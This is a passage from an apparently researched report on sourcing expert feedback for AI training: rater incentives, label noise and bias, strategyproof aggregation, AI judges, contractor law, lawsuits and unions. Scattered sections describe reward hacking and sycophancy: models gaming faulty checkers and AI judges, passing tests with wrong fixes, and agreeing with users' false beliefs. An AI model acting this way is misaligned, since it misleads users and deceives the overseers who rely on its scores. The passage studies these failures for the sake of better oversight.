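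The switch comes when a full investigation costs the expert about 5% of what a wrong decision costs the buyer, or about $50 if a wrong decision costs $1,000. At that point, the best equal rewards are about $161 each, and the buyer pays in 73% of cases, for an average payment of about $118. The best single reward is higher, about $185, but the buyer pays it in only 45% of cases, so the average payment falls to about $83. The buyer makes more mistakes with a single reward, and at the switching point the cost of those extra mistakes equals the savings.

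The expert who is 80% sure that a task is sound would search with full effort under equal rewards, but with about 37% of full effort if the buyer paid only for flaws. They would then find a flaw about 7% of the time. An expert who already suspects a flaw still searches hard and is paid often. If investigation becomes much more expensive, some of these payments are wasted, because the buyer would reject the task whether or not the expert found proof.

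In Zou's model, the two possible mistakes are equally bad, so the reward for one kind of evidence comes from the effort of searching, not from extra concern about flawed tasks. The model also has only two possible answers, while a rubric or a diagnosis has many. In practice, evidence may be easier to fake than the model allows, particularly with a chatbot's help.

The expert in the model has no stake in the buyer's decision either. Paying for evidence gives such an expert a reason to work and to hand over what they find. An employee whose job depends on what a machine learns from the evidence might give up a $185 reward to withhold the evidence. Zou suggests future research on experts who care about the outcome.

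### When payment changes what people contribute

All these schemes assume that better-designed payments bring better work. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, also known as *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying heavily on pay can make data worse. They draw on a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked to draw. Raters judged the drawings of children who were promised a reward slightly worse than those of the others, and once the rewards stopped, these children spent less time drawing.

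Santy and colleagues think something similar happens on data platforms. When a platform pays by the piece and splits the work into tiny repetitive tasks, people lose interest and look for shortcuts. The platform responds with more bonuses and tighter control, which makes the work even less interesting. They contrast this with Wikipedia, whose unpaid contributors write because they care about a subject or belong to a community.

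Some of the crowd experiments fit this argument. In the 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, workers told directly not to use AI wrote summaries that kept fewer of the important keywords, even among the summaries that appeared to be human-written. But the people who would otherwise have used AI may have been weaker writers, and the comparison now included summaries they wrote themselves. The useless answers that followed the ban on copying and pasting may also have come from people who never meant to make an effort.

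The essay reports no new experiment, and children using felt-tip pens are in a very different situation from lawyers writing rubrics. Most expert contractors take the work for the money, so they may have little interest in the work itself to lose. Some do find it interesting. Katya enjoyed working with the models on her first project and said it felt like a real job.

Santy and colleagues would rather collect data from activities people enjoy, such as games. In the ESP Game of 2004, two players saw the same picture and tried to type the same word, and their matches produced millions of image labels. But few bankers would do professional work such as modeling a buyout for fun. Santy and colleagues also accept that people who contribute data through games should be fairly compensated. They suggest paying players afterwards without announcing it beforehand, so that they don't start playing for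 the money. However, the payment could surprise each player only once, and people who need the income for rent couldn't plan around it.

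## What unreliable contributions do to a model trained on human feedback

Suppose several doctors compare a model's answers about a drug. One is tired and clicks on the worse answer, which is a random mistake. All of them are slightly too impressed by confident answers, which is a shared bias. None of them mentions that the drug is dangerous for people with a rare enzyme deficiency, which is missing knowledge. A developer can make up for random mistakes by collecting more labels, but this doesn't help with shared bias or missing knowledge.

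### Random mistakes

Say that careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. If raters accidentally flip a fraction ε of their labels, a label favours A with probability

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

The information in preference labels is how far they are from an even split between two answers. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies that distance by (1 − 2ε). With 20% of labels flipped, a 90% preference for answer A looks like a 74% preference. The reward model then scores A about 1.0 points higher than the other answer instead of 2.2. It still ranks the answers correctly, but training pushes the language model towards A less strongly.

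Chance variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect the weaker signal with the same confidence.

| Labels flipped (ε) | Signal left (1 − 2ε) | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |

At 50%, the labels carry no information. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves an error bound with the same scaling for a method that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. The multiples in the table apply to close comparisons. They are higher for pairs on which careful raters nearly all agree, but those pairs need few labels anyway.

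A rater who guesses is wrong half the time, so if 40% of the labels are guesses, the error rate ε is 20%. The developer would then save money by using careful raters, as long as they charged less than 2.8 times as much per label.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that mistakes are also more common on difficult questions. If raters get 10% of labels wrong on easy pairs and 30% on hard ones, a hard pair needs four times as many labels to give an equally strong signal. The paper also warns that reward models tend to memorize wrong labels, in which case the errors don't average out.

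Reward models can learn from quite noisy labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model averaged 84.3% accuracy on a standard test when the researchers added no noise to its training labels. Accuracy fell to 75.7% when they made half the labels arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to guessing, when they made all of them arbitrary.

The same arithmetic applies when a computer grades the model's answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures the grader's quality as J, which is 1 minus the share of wrong answers it accepts minus the share of right answers it rejects. If both shares are ε, J equals 1 − 2ε. In theory, the model improves if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

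Real training is less predictable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, covers an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. One model still scored 72.0% on a test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%, although J was still 0.4.

### How much raters agree

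A developer rarely knows how many labels are wrong, but it can measure how often two raters agree. If every case has one better answer and raters err independently at the same rate, the multiple in the table equals 1/(2a − 1), where a is the share of cases on which two raters agree.

In *GDPval* (2025), the paper on OpenAI's benchmark, the expert graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. By this formula, they were wrong about 18% of the time, and the developer needs 2.4 times as many labels from them as from perfect judges. Each comparison took more than an hour, so the extra labels would be expensive.

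The formula treats all disagreement as error, but experts can also disagree because they have different standards. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written answers to invented messages about mental health. Although the psychiatrists had first practised together for 90 minutes, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers. They disagreed more about answers on suicide than those on attention disorders.

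On one item, psychiatrists rated how clearly an answer set out the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2 out of 5, because the answers rarely reminded the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average of 3.8. Averaging the two psychiatrists' scores gives about 3, which matches neither one's standard. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make that average more precise.

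Detailed criteria help raters agree. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians using a detailed rubric had an average agreement of 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they agreed less on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly (0.48 to 0.69). Somebody must also choose the criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience grading at business schools each wrote their own rubrics and often gave the same answer different amounts of partial credit.

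One person's ratings can also be inconsistent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In one dataset, 20% of these pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, probably because there was little in it to judge.

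In the other dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This suggests the inconsistency isn't just random error. But someone who rates almost everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select strict raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

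### Shared bias

The psychiatrists' disagreement was at least visible. If all raters have the same bias, they agree with one another and the data looks good.

Suppose careful judges would prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, but raters enjoy flattery and choose the accurate answer only 45% of the time. With 100 labels, the developer's estimate is 45%, give or take 5 percentage points. Collecting 10,000 labels shrinks the margin of error to half a point but leaves the estimate at 45%, so the developer only becomes more confident that flattery is better.

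Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how such a bias affects a model's behaviour. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. If raters tend to prefer agreement to correction, the reward model scores agreement higher. In the standard theory, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference in reward and β is how strongly training favours higher reward.

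A small bias can therefore have a large effect. If raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, the reward gap is about 0.41 and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that agreed with 20% of false beliefs before training would agree with 27% at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. This assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward and that all corrections earn the same lower reward.

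To look for this gap in practice, Shapira and colleagues took many questions containing a user's mistake and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They showed that the gap in reward affects behaviour, but didn't trace the gap back to particular raters.

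A bias can do far more damage than random errors, even if it rarely affects the model's early answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result. It ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, because the model could add the word and still do the arithmetic.

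Human graders could create similar loopholes if, for example, a project's time limit leads all of them to reward neat formatting without checking the numbers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could also shift many graders' judgements in the same direction. The paper proposes ways to test for this effect but does not measure it.

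### Missing knowledge

If no doctor mentions the enzyme deficiency, no label or criterion rewards the model for warning about it. If a rubric has ten criteria and omits the warning, an answer that includes it and an otherwise identical answer that doesn't can both meet all ten and earn the same reward. If one of the ten rewards brevity, training may teach the model to leave the warning out.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tests rubrics for such gaps by having one AI model insert errors into another's medical answers and then grading both versions. If no criterion covers the error, the score usually stays the same. This method finds only the kinds of error that a person or model comes up with.

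Asking more experts helps if they leave things out independently. If five experts each have a 60% chance of omitting the warning, there is an 8% chance that all of them omit it. The developer then has to combine their lists instead of taking a majority vote. But if experts omit the warning for the same reason, such as protecting the same kind of job, asking five may be little better than asking one. The developer also couldn't tell from their agreement whether they had withheld the warning or had never heard of it.

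### Raters who want to steer the model

Some raters care what the model will do. Suppose five surgeons each say how many days of rest a model should recommend after an operation, and the developer uses the average. Four of them answer 4, 5, 5 and 6. The fifth thinks the model should recommend 10 days, but an honest answer would raise the average only to 6. By answering 30, the fifth surgeon can raise it to 10.

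If the developer uses the median (the middle answer), the recommendation is 5 days whether the fifth surgeon answers 10 or 30. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others do.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that existing methods for combining different people's preference labels aren't strategyproof. In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't really matter to anyone.

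Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can manipulate, will in the worst case produce a model at most 1/k as good for the group as the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. With five raters, the limit is a fifth. This limit follows from a result in voting theory that a rule nobody can manipulate must, in the worst case, either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

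Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour separately. Their method has three steps:

1. From each rater's labels, estimate how much that person values each feature, along with a range of uncertainty.
2. For each feature, take the median across raters, which also has a range.
3. Choose the model that does best if the true values are the least favourable ones in that range.

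Raters can still gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as each rater labels more examples. The trained model approaches the best one for the group as the numbers of raters and labels grow. Each rater must label a wide range of examples, which may be unrealistic for a contractor whose project lasts a few days.

The method protects a group against a minority that exaggerates. It protects much less if most of the experts want the same distortion, because the median then moves with them. It also assumes that the raters represent the people the model should serve, so an "honest" label is one that reflects what the rater wants. A lawyer who wants the model to send every client to a lawyer can honestly say so. The method also cannot account for an exception that nobody mentions.

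Other researchers use payments to encourage honest reports. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that under many payment schemes honest reports earn the most only on average, while real pay often depends on reaching a threshold. A contractor who would lose a project by falling below a quality score may prefer a safe answer to an honest one. Zhang and colleagues design a scheme for yes-or-no judgements in which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold.

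*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) does the same for rankings. The scheme pays each rater according to how many pairs of items they order the same way as a randomly chosen colleague. The proof requires colleagues' rankings to tend towards the same true order. As with the agreement payments described earlier, raters who all copy one chatbot would be paid well. The payments also have to outweigh whatever the raters gain by influencing the model.

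### When the expert has a stake

Human feedback is one of the main ways to align a model, which means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend. As models take on harder work, fewer people can tell a good answer from one that only looks good. The developer has to rely on the few who can, and some of them may lose income if the model succeeds. A biased grade from one of these experts is also harder to catch, because few others could check it.

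A grader who takes two points off every attempt doesn't affect what a model learns, because the usual training formula compares the model's attempts with one another. A preference label can't be harsh, since the rater has to choose one of the answers. Harsh grading affects training when an expert is harsher on some answers than on others. If accountants mark down only the answers that complete a tax return without recommending an accountant, the model will learn to recommend one. Harshness towards every answer does matter in a test that decides whether a model is good enough to release.

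A contractor who wants a project to continue could also have a reason to be too generous or too critical. Approving weak answers may keep the project going if the client would cancel it for lack of progress. If the project ends when the model stops making mistakes, as Carolina Perez Sands's did, the contractor benefits from continuing to find them.

Nobody seems to have measured either bias in experts who train models for a living. The closest studies concern people's general attitudes to AI:

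- In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers scored other workers who had received recommendations from an AI. Following three more of these recommendations cost a worker about 1.1 points, more than a wrong answer did. But the evaluators were penalizing people for relying on AI and were not grading the AI itself.
- In an experiment by Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, 556 people judged literary passages by a human author and by GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. They favoured passages labelled as human.
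- In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave human-written research proposals an average of 3.5 out of 5 and AI-written ones between 3.3 and 3.7. They showed no sign of grading a rival harshly. AI reviewers, by contrast, scored the AI-written proposals almost a full point higher than the human ones.

Jafari and colleagues note that the psychiatrists' views on whether AI should offer mental health support at all partly shaped their ratings. Holding such a view is closer to having a stake in the result, but the study didn't separate those views from clinical judgement.

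A vendor could measure the bias by giving experts the same answers to grade and telling a randomly chosen half of the experts that the project will end once the model passes. Hiding which answers come from a model would reduce harsh grading of AI, although experts may recognize the model's style.

### What could replace expert judgement

Checking a model's work automatically, for example by running a program's tests, removes graders who might want to protect their jobs, but people usually supply the tests and answer keys. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 examples from a public dataset for teaching models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them (62%). Five models trained on the original examples were 5–12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A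 wrong answer key penalizes the right answer every time the model tries the question, so further attempts don't average out the error.

Zhu and Kang also re-examined earlier claims that models learn mathematics almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They found that about 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the data were right. After they removed these, accuracy was 8–10% lower with training on wrong answers than with training on right ones.

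Human review doesn't make tests complete either. SWE-bench Verified consists of the tasks that OpenAI kept after its programmers reviewed them. In a study covered by Gupta and Joshi, an AI attacker that could revise its attempts found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of the tasks sampled from this set. Even a computer-checked mathematical proof establishes only the statement given to the computer, and a person still has to decide whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

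**Feedback from other models.** An AI judge can apply detailed criteria about as well as a doctor. In the clinical reasoning benchmark, the judge's agreement with the majority of three physicians was 0.86, slightly higher than the physicians' agreement with one another. With less guidance, judges can be far too lenient. In *CLExEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, passed nearly half of the clinical answers that experts had agreed were failures. Gupta and Joshi also describe a model that learned to exploit an AI judge that favored phrases that sound like the start of careful reasoning. By the end, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

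Adding more judges helps less than it seems, because they make similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. At that correlation, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, by the usual formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than five. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

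Developers still need people to write the criteria that AI judges apply and to check the judges on cases where the right verdict is known. An AI judge may repeat biases from the human preferences it was trained on.

The same formula applies to people, so five experts with the same training and the same fear of replacement may provide little more information than one. A developer could make its group of experts more independent by including specialists from other countries, or retired ones, who have less income to protect. Disclosing some details about the experts would help outsiders judge the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, lists graders' qualifications, employers, recruitment and level of agreement among the details developers should report.

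A model can also learn from real outcomes, as NYUTron did from hospital readmissions. Outcomes can correct a bias that every expert shares and reveal a danger that nobody mentioned. But people decide which outcomes to record, and a return to hospital is only a rough sign of poor care. Outcomes can also take years to arrive, and other causes affect them.

Rare exceptions are the hardest to learn from observed outcomes. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a developer would have to follow about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A specialist who knows about the danger could describe it in one sentence.

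## Contracts, employment status and unions

Expert contractors usually accept a vendor's contract as written, because the vendor can offer the work to someone else. Employees have more legal protections, including a right to organize, but lawmakers wrote most of them before companies began training models on their employees' work.

### The usual contract

The contractor normally assigns all rights in the work to the vendor, which passes them on to the developer. Other clauses make it harder to ask for better terms. A contractor barred from discussing a project can't easily compare its terms with those of similar projects, or learn that the client urgently needs it finished. The vendor keeps the records of hours and activity from its monitoring software, so a contractor claiming unpaid time may have only personal notes as evidence. Complaining is also risky because the vendor can end the contract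 at any time without giving a reason.

Many platform contracts in the US also require disputes to go to a private arbitrator, one worker at a time. If a vendor owed 10,000 contractors $600 each, few lawyers would take a single $600 case, but many would take a joint one worth $6 million. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that companies may require even employees to give up joint claims this way.

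An arbitration clause can backfire on a company if enough people file individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate separately with more than 5,000 couriers, at about $1,900 in fees per courier. This is harder for data workers to organize if they don't know who else was on their project.

### Work for hire and behavioural records

Under the US Copyright Act of 1976, an employer is the legal author of anything an employee writes as part of the job, unless the two agree otherwise in writing. Lawyers call such writing a "work made for hire". A bank therefore owns its analyst's spreadsheet from the start.

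Freelancers own the copyright in their work by default. A written agreement can make a commissioned work a work for hire only if the work belongs to one of nine categories. Two of these are tests and answer material for tests, so a vendor might argue that a rubric qualifies. But in California, a company that signs such an agreement with a freelancer becomes that person's employer for workers' compensation and unemployment insurance. An assignment of rights gives the vendor nearly the same control without triggering that rule.

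The rules on who owns employees' work fit records of their behaviour badly. In *AI and Captured Capital*, Ajunwa (2025) calls the data that employers take from workers "captured capital", because employers can profit from it and workers have little real chance to refuse. Employers could claim this data under the work-for-hire rule, or under a similar patent doctrine that can require people hired to solve a problem to hand over the resulting inventions. Ajunwa argues that both rules cover finished products, not the process of making them. On this view, owning an analyst's spreadsheet doesn't automatically give the employer ownership of the record of every click and correction that led to it.

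The argument is convincing against an employer that claims a log of mouse movements under copyright, but it doesn't show that the analyst owns the log. Copyright excludes processes no matter who claims them, so the log may have no owner, and the employer controls it simply because it runs the computers. Ajunwa also appeals to John Locke's theory that people own what their labour creates, but accepts that the theory works poorly for data whose value comes from combining many people's records.

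The distinction is less helpful for emails and internal documents, which are finished pieces of writing. Ajunwa gives the example of messages sent by employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Investigators collected the messages, and AI researchers have used them for years to teach software how people communicate at work. Employers have a strong copyright claim to most messages that staff write as part of their jobs.

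### Contractor or employee?

US employees have a right to the minimum wage and, in many jobs, to overtime pay. Most private-sector employees can also form a union that their employer must bargain with. Independent contractors generally have none of these rights, which is why many disputes with vendors are about whether the workers are employees or contractors.

California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

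- It doesn't control how the person does the work.
- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The person has an established trade or business of the same kind.

A vendor that sets time targets and tracks its contractors' screens would struggle to prove the first. It could argue on the second that its business is introducing experts to developers, but a court might answer that the vendor sells training data, which the contractors make. A translator with other clients might satisfy the third. The state applies a looser test to some licensed professionals, such as lawyers and accountants, when they practise their profession, but a lawyer who writes rubrics may not be practising law.

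Workers have taken these questions to court:

- **Scale AI.** In December 2024 a former worker on its Outlier platform sued in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging misclassification and unpaid wages. A second worker filed a similar suit the following month, alleging pay below the minimum wage. Also in January 2025, a group of contractors sued in federal court in California over psychological harm from violent and disturbing material.
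- **Surge AI.** In May 2025 a contractor filed a proposed class action in San Francisco Superior Court. It accused the company of misclassifying workers to avoid paying for benefits and for time spent in training.

The US Department of Labor also investigated whether Scale complied with federal wage law, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025. This left enforcement at Scale largely to private lawsuits and state authorities.

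The amounts matter most to low-paid workers. A California worker who waits eight unpaid hours a week for tasks would be owed at least another $135 a week at the 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour, if a court decided that they were an employee and that the waiting counted as work. An attorney earning $400 an hour has less to gain from a minimum wage, but might benefit from overtime rules or collective bargaining.

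### Sama's closure

Sama, a contractor, rather than Facebook, employed the moderators in Nairobi who reviewed violent and sexual posts on Facebook. Moderation is a different job from writing rubrics, but Sama also labelled text for OpenAI under a similar outsourcing arrangement. The moderators' case tests whether workers can hold a contractor's client responsible.

Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung in 2019 after he tried to organize a strike. Motaung went to court in May 2022. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that another 43 moderators sued in March 2023. They argued that Meta was responsible for their working conditions because it benefited from the work and controlled parts of it. The group grew to about 200 people seeking $1.6 billion in compensation, according to WTOP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1000 workers*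 (2026). They describe watching videos of murder and child abuse for hours without enough access to counsellors.

Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it wasn't based in the country. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* records. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Meta owed the moderators anything. The two sides had agreed to mediation in August 2023, but this did not end the dispute. In February 2026 the Employment and Labour Relations Court postponed a further ruling, which delayed progress towards a trial.

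In a separate case, 30 former moderators accuse Meta and Sama's Kenyan company of abuse and intimidation and are seeking about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

Meta ended its contract with Sama in 2026, after Sama's workers disclosed that they had been reviewing intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. In April, Sama announced more than 1,000 layoffs in Kenya. On 9 November, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that creditors had been told by letter that the company was winding down and selling its assets.

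Sama blamed the lawsuits, but losing a client as large as Meta probably also contributed. A company in liquidation usually pays secured lenders before people with undecided claims for damages, so the moderators may recover little from Sama even if they win. This makes their claim against Meta more important.

The closure also limits what voluntary standards can achieve. In December 2025, Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates companies on working conditions, published an assessment of Sama that summarized changes the company had made. Less than a year later, Sama was closing. The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, responded by calling for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators Who Say the Job Damaged* that the organization objects to workers having to pursue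 the contractor while the company that benefits keeps its distance.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta met a different kind of resistance when it tried to collect data from its own employees. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and took occasional screenshots. Meta's models could write code but still had trouble with ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu, so the company wanted examples of people doing them.

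Meta employees could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), they worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some also feared that Meta would use the data to build systems that could replace them. A petition against the programme had more than 1,500 signatures by early June, when *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported Meta's first concession, which let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption.

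In *We have heard your concerns*, Hale (2026) thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption. The petitioners weren't satisfied and demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever". The petition eventually passed 1,800 signatures.

Meta halted the programme on 22 June after an engineer discovered that people across the company could read the collected data. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta said it was stopping the collection while it investigated.

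The pauses and exemptions followed the protest, but weeks of petitioning did not stop the recording. Meta suspended it once the data exposure came to light. The protest may still have made the suspension more likely, because Meta already knew how many employees objected.

In mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled. Meta indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. That would go much further than a 30-minute pause, but Meta said this after both the petition and the exposure, so it's hard to say which prompted it. Meta has not explained how it used the data it had already collected, or whether it trained any models on it.

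The employees had some advantages over expert contractors. They could reach one another through the company's own systems, and US labour law protects most employees who jointly object to their working conditions, even without a union. No vendor could supply Meta with the recorded habits of its own staff, but Meta could have paid other people to demonstrate dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. The petitioners' bargaining power therefore probably came more from the trouble they could cause inside the company than from the scarcity of their data.

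### What organized workers have obtained

In the US, people who rate Google's AI products have joined the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America. The union admits contractors' staff even where no employer recognizes it. Raters employed by the outsourcing company Appen received a pay rise in January 2023 after a campaign with the union. Google ended its contract with Appen in early 2024, and many of the jobs were lost. There is no proof that the campaign was the reason. But a client can end such a contract for any reason, and a union that has won better terms from the contractor can then no longer enforce them. The raters at GlobalLogic, who later faced layoffs and complained of retaliation, were in a similar position.

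In Kenya, more than 150 workers from several outsourcing companies voted in May 2023 to form the African Content Moderators Union. The Data Labelers Association followed in 2025 and also accepts freelancers who find work through online platforms. These groups have drawn attention to working conditions and helped isolated workers find one another. So far, the moderators' main legal gain has been the court ruling that Meta can be sued in Kenya.

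Actors have won more detailed rules. Ajunwa describes a background actor whom a studio sent to a trailer for a body scan after a few days of filming. The crew told her to look scared, then surprised, while cameras recorded her. Nobody told her whether or how the studio would use the digital copy. Other actors said they were afraid to refuse.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike for 118 days in 2023. The contract that followed, which ran until June 2026, required studios to get an actor's consent before making or using a digital replica and to describe the intended use. If a studio used a replica made during an actor's employment to create new scenes for the same film, it generally had to pay for the days the actor would have spent performing them. Studios also couldn't use replicas of background actors to avoid hiring the minimum number of people the contract required.

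SAG-AFTRA could halt productions, whereas a vendor can easily replace striking contractors. A digital replica is also easier to regulate than most training data, because viewers can see whose face is on the screen but can't tell from a model's answer which accountant's rubric improved it. The 2023 contract did not ban studios from training AI models on actors' performances.

Strikes have done less for moderators. Motaung lost his job after trying to organize one. TikTok's moderators in Berlin, who had a legal right to strike as employees, stopped work and got severance pay but couldn't save their department. A company that has already decided to replace its moderators loses little when they stop working, so a strike over a model's use is likely to be more effective before the model is ready.

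### The rules in force in late 2026

The law in this area depends heavily on where a worker lives:

| Rule | Whom it covers | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who do platform work in the EU, wherever the platform is based | The deadline for national laws was 2 December |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Employees and contractors whose personal data an organization in the EU handles, and some people in the EU whose data goes to organizations elsewhere | In force since 2018 |
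| California's consumer privacy law | Employees, contractors and job applicants in California, if the business is large enough | In force, with full rights for workers since 2023 |
| International Labour Organization (ILO) convention on platform work | Workers in countries that ratify it | Not yet binding on any country |

The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organize paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. This probably includes most large data vendors. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides what counts as direction and control, so the same contractor could be an employee in one country and self-employed in another.

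Several protections apply regardless of employment status. A platform may not process private conversations or data about a worker's emotional state. A human must make any decision to close an account, and the worker can demand an explanation. Platforms must also provide a private way for workers to contact one another, which would reduce the isolation caused by vendors' secrecy. Countries must give similar protection to people who work through a subcontractor.

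A directive takes effect through national laws. If a country misses the deadline for passing them, a worker there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a lawsuit against a private company.

The GDPR limits what an employer can do with records it already has. An organization that collects personal data for one purpose, such as running its email system, generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one. It also needs a legal basis for training a model on the data. Consent rarely works, because regulators doubt that an employee can freely refuse an employer. Employers tend to rely on "legitimate interest" instead, which requires them to show that the training serves a real need, that less intrusive data wouldn't be enough, and that the employees' interests don't outweigh that need. A programme like MCI would struggle to meet the second condition, since volunteers could instead be recorded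 doing tasks such as using a dropdown menu. In Germany, an employer must also get the agreement of the works council, where one exists, before introducing software that can monitor staff.

The GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. If an employer thoroughly anonymizes a set of expert corrections, it can train a model on them without the GDPR's limits, even though the skill they contain is just as useful to the model. Data protection law therefore protects workers' privacy much better than their future income.

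California gives workers more control over their data than most US states do. Ajunwa lists their rights to know what an employer collects, get a copy, have it corrected or deleted, and opt out of its sale. But the right to opt out of a sale doesn't stop an employer from training its own model, and deleting a record has little effect after the training is done. A few other states, including New York, require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring, but notice alone doesn't let staff refuse it.

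Most of these laws do not protect a labeller in Nairobi who works for an American vendor. The ILO, the United Nations agency for labour standards, could help such workers. In June 2025 its member states decided to negotiate a binding convention on platform work and a non-binding recommendation, and planned the final round of talks for June 2026. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after two countries have ratified them, and bind only the countries that ratify. A Kenyan labeller would therefore gain enforceable rights only if Kenya ratified the convention and its courts or labour inspectors could make a foreign platform comply.

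## Royalties, data ownership and selling as a group

Contractors and employees whose work trains a model usually get nothing more if the model makes a lot of money. Reformers have proposed giving them ownership of their data, a share of later profits or the power to sell as a group. These proposals would affect pay, data quality and the speed of AI progress in different ways.

### Who should own the records of work?

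Cullen and colleagues use the two-period model described earlier, in which an employer trains a system on its workers' records and then renegotiates their pay, to compare three rules:

- **Ban.** The employer may not train on work records.
- **Individual ownership.** Each worker negotiates over their own labour and data. If the talks fail, the employer loses both but keeps the other workers' data.
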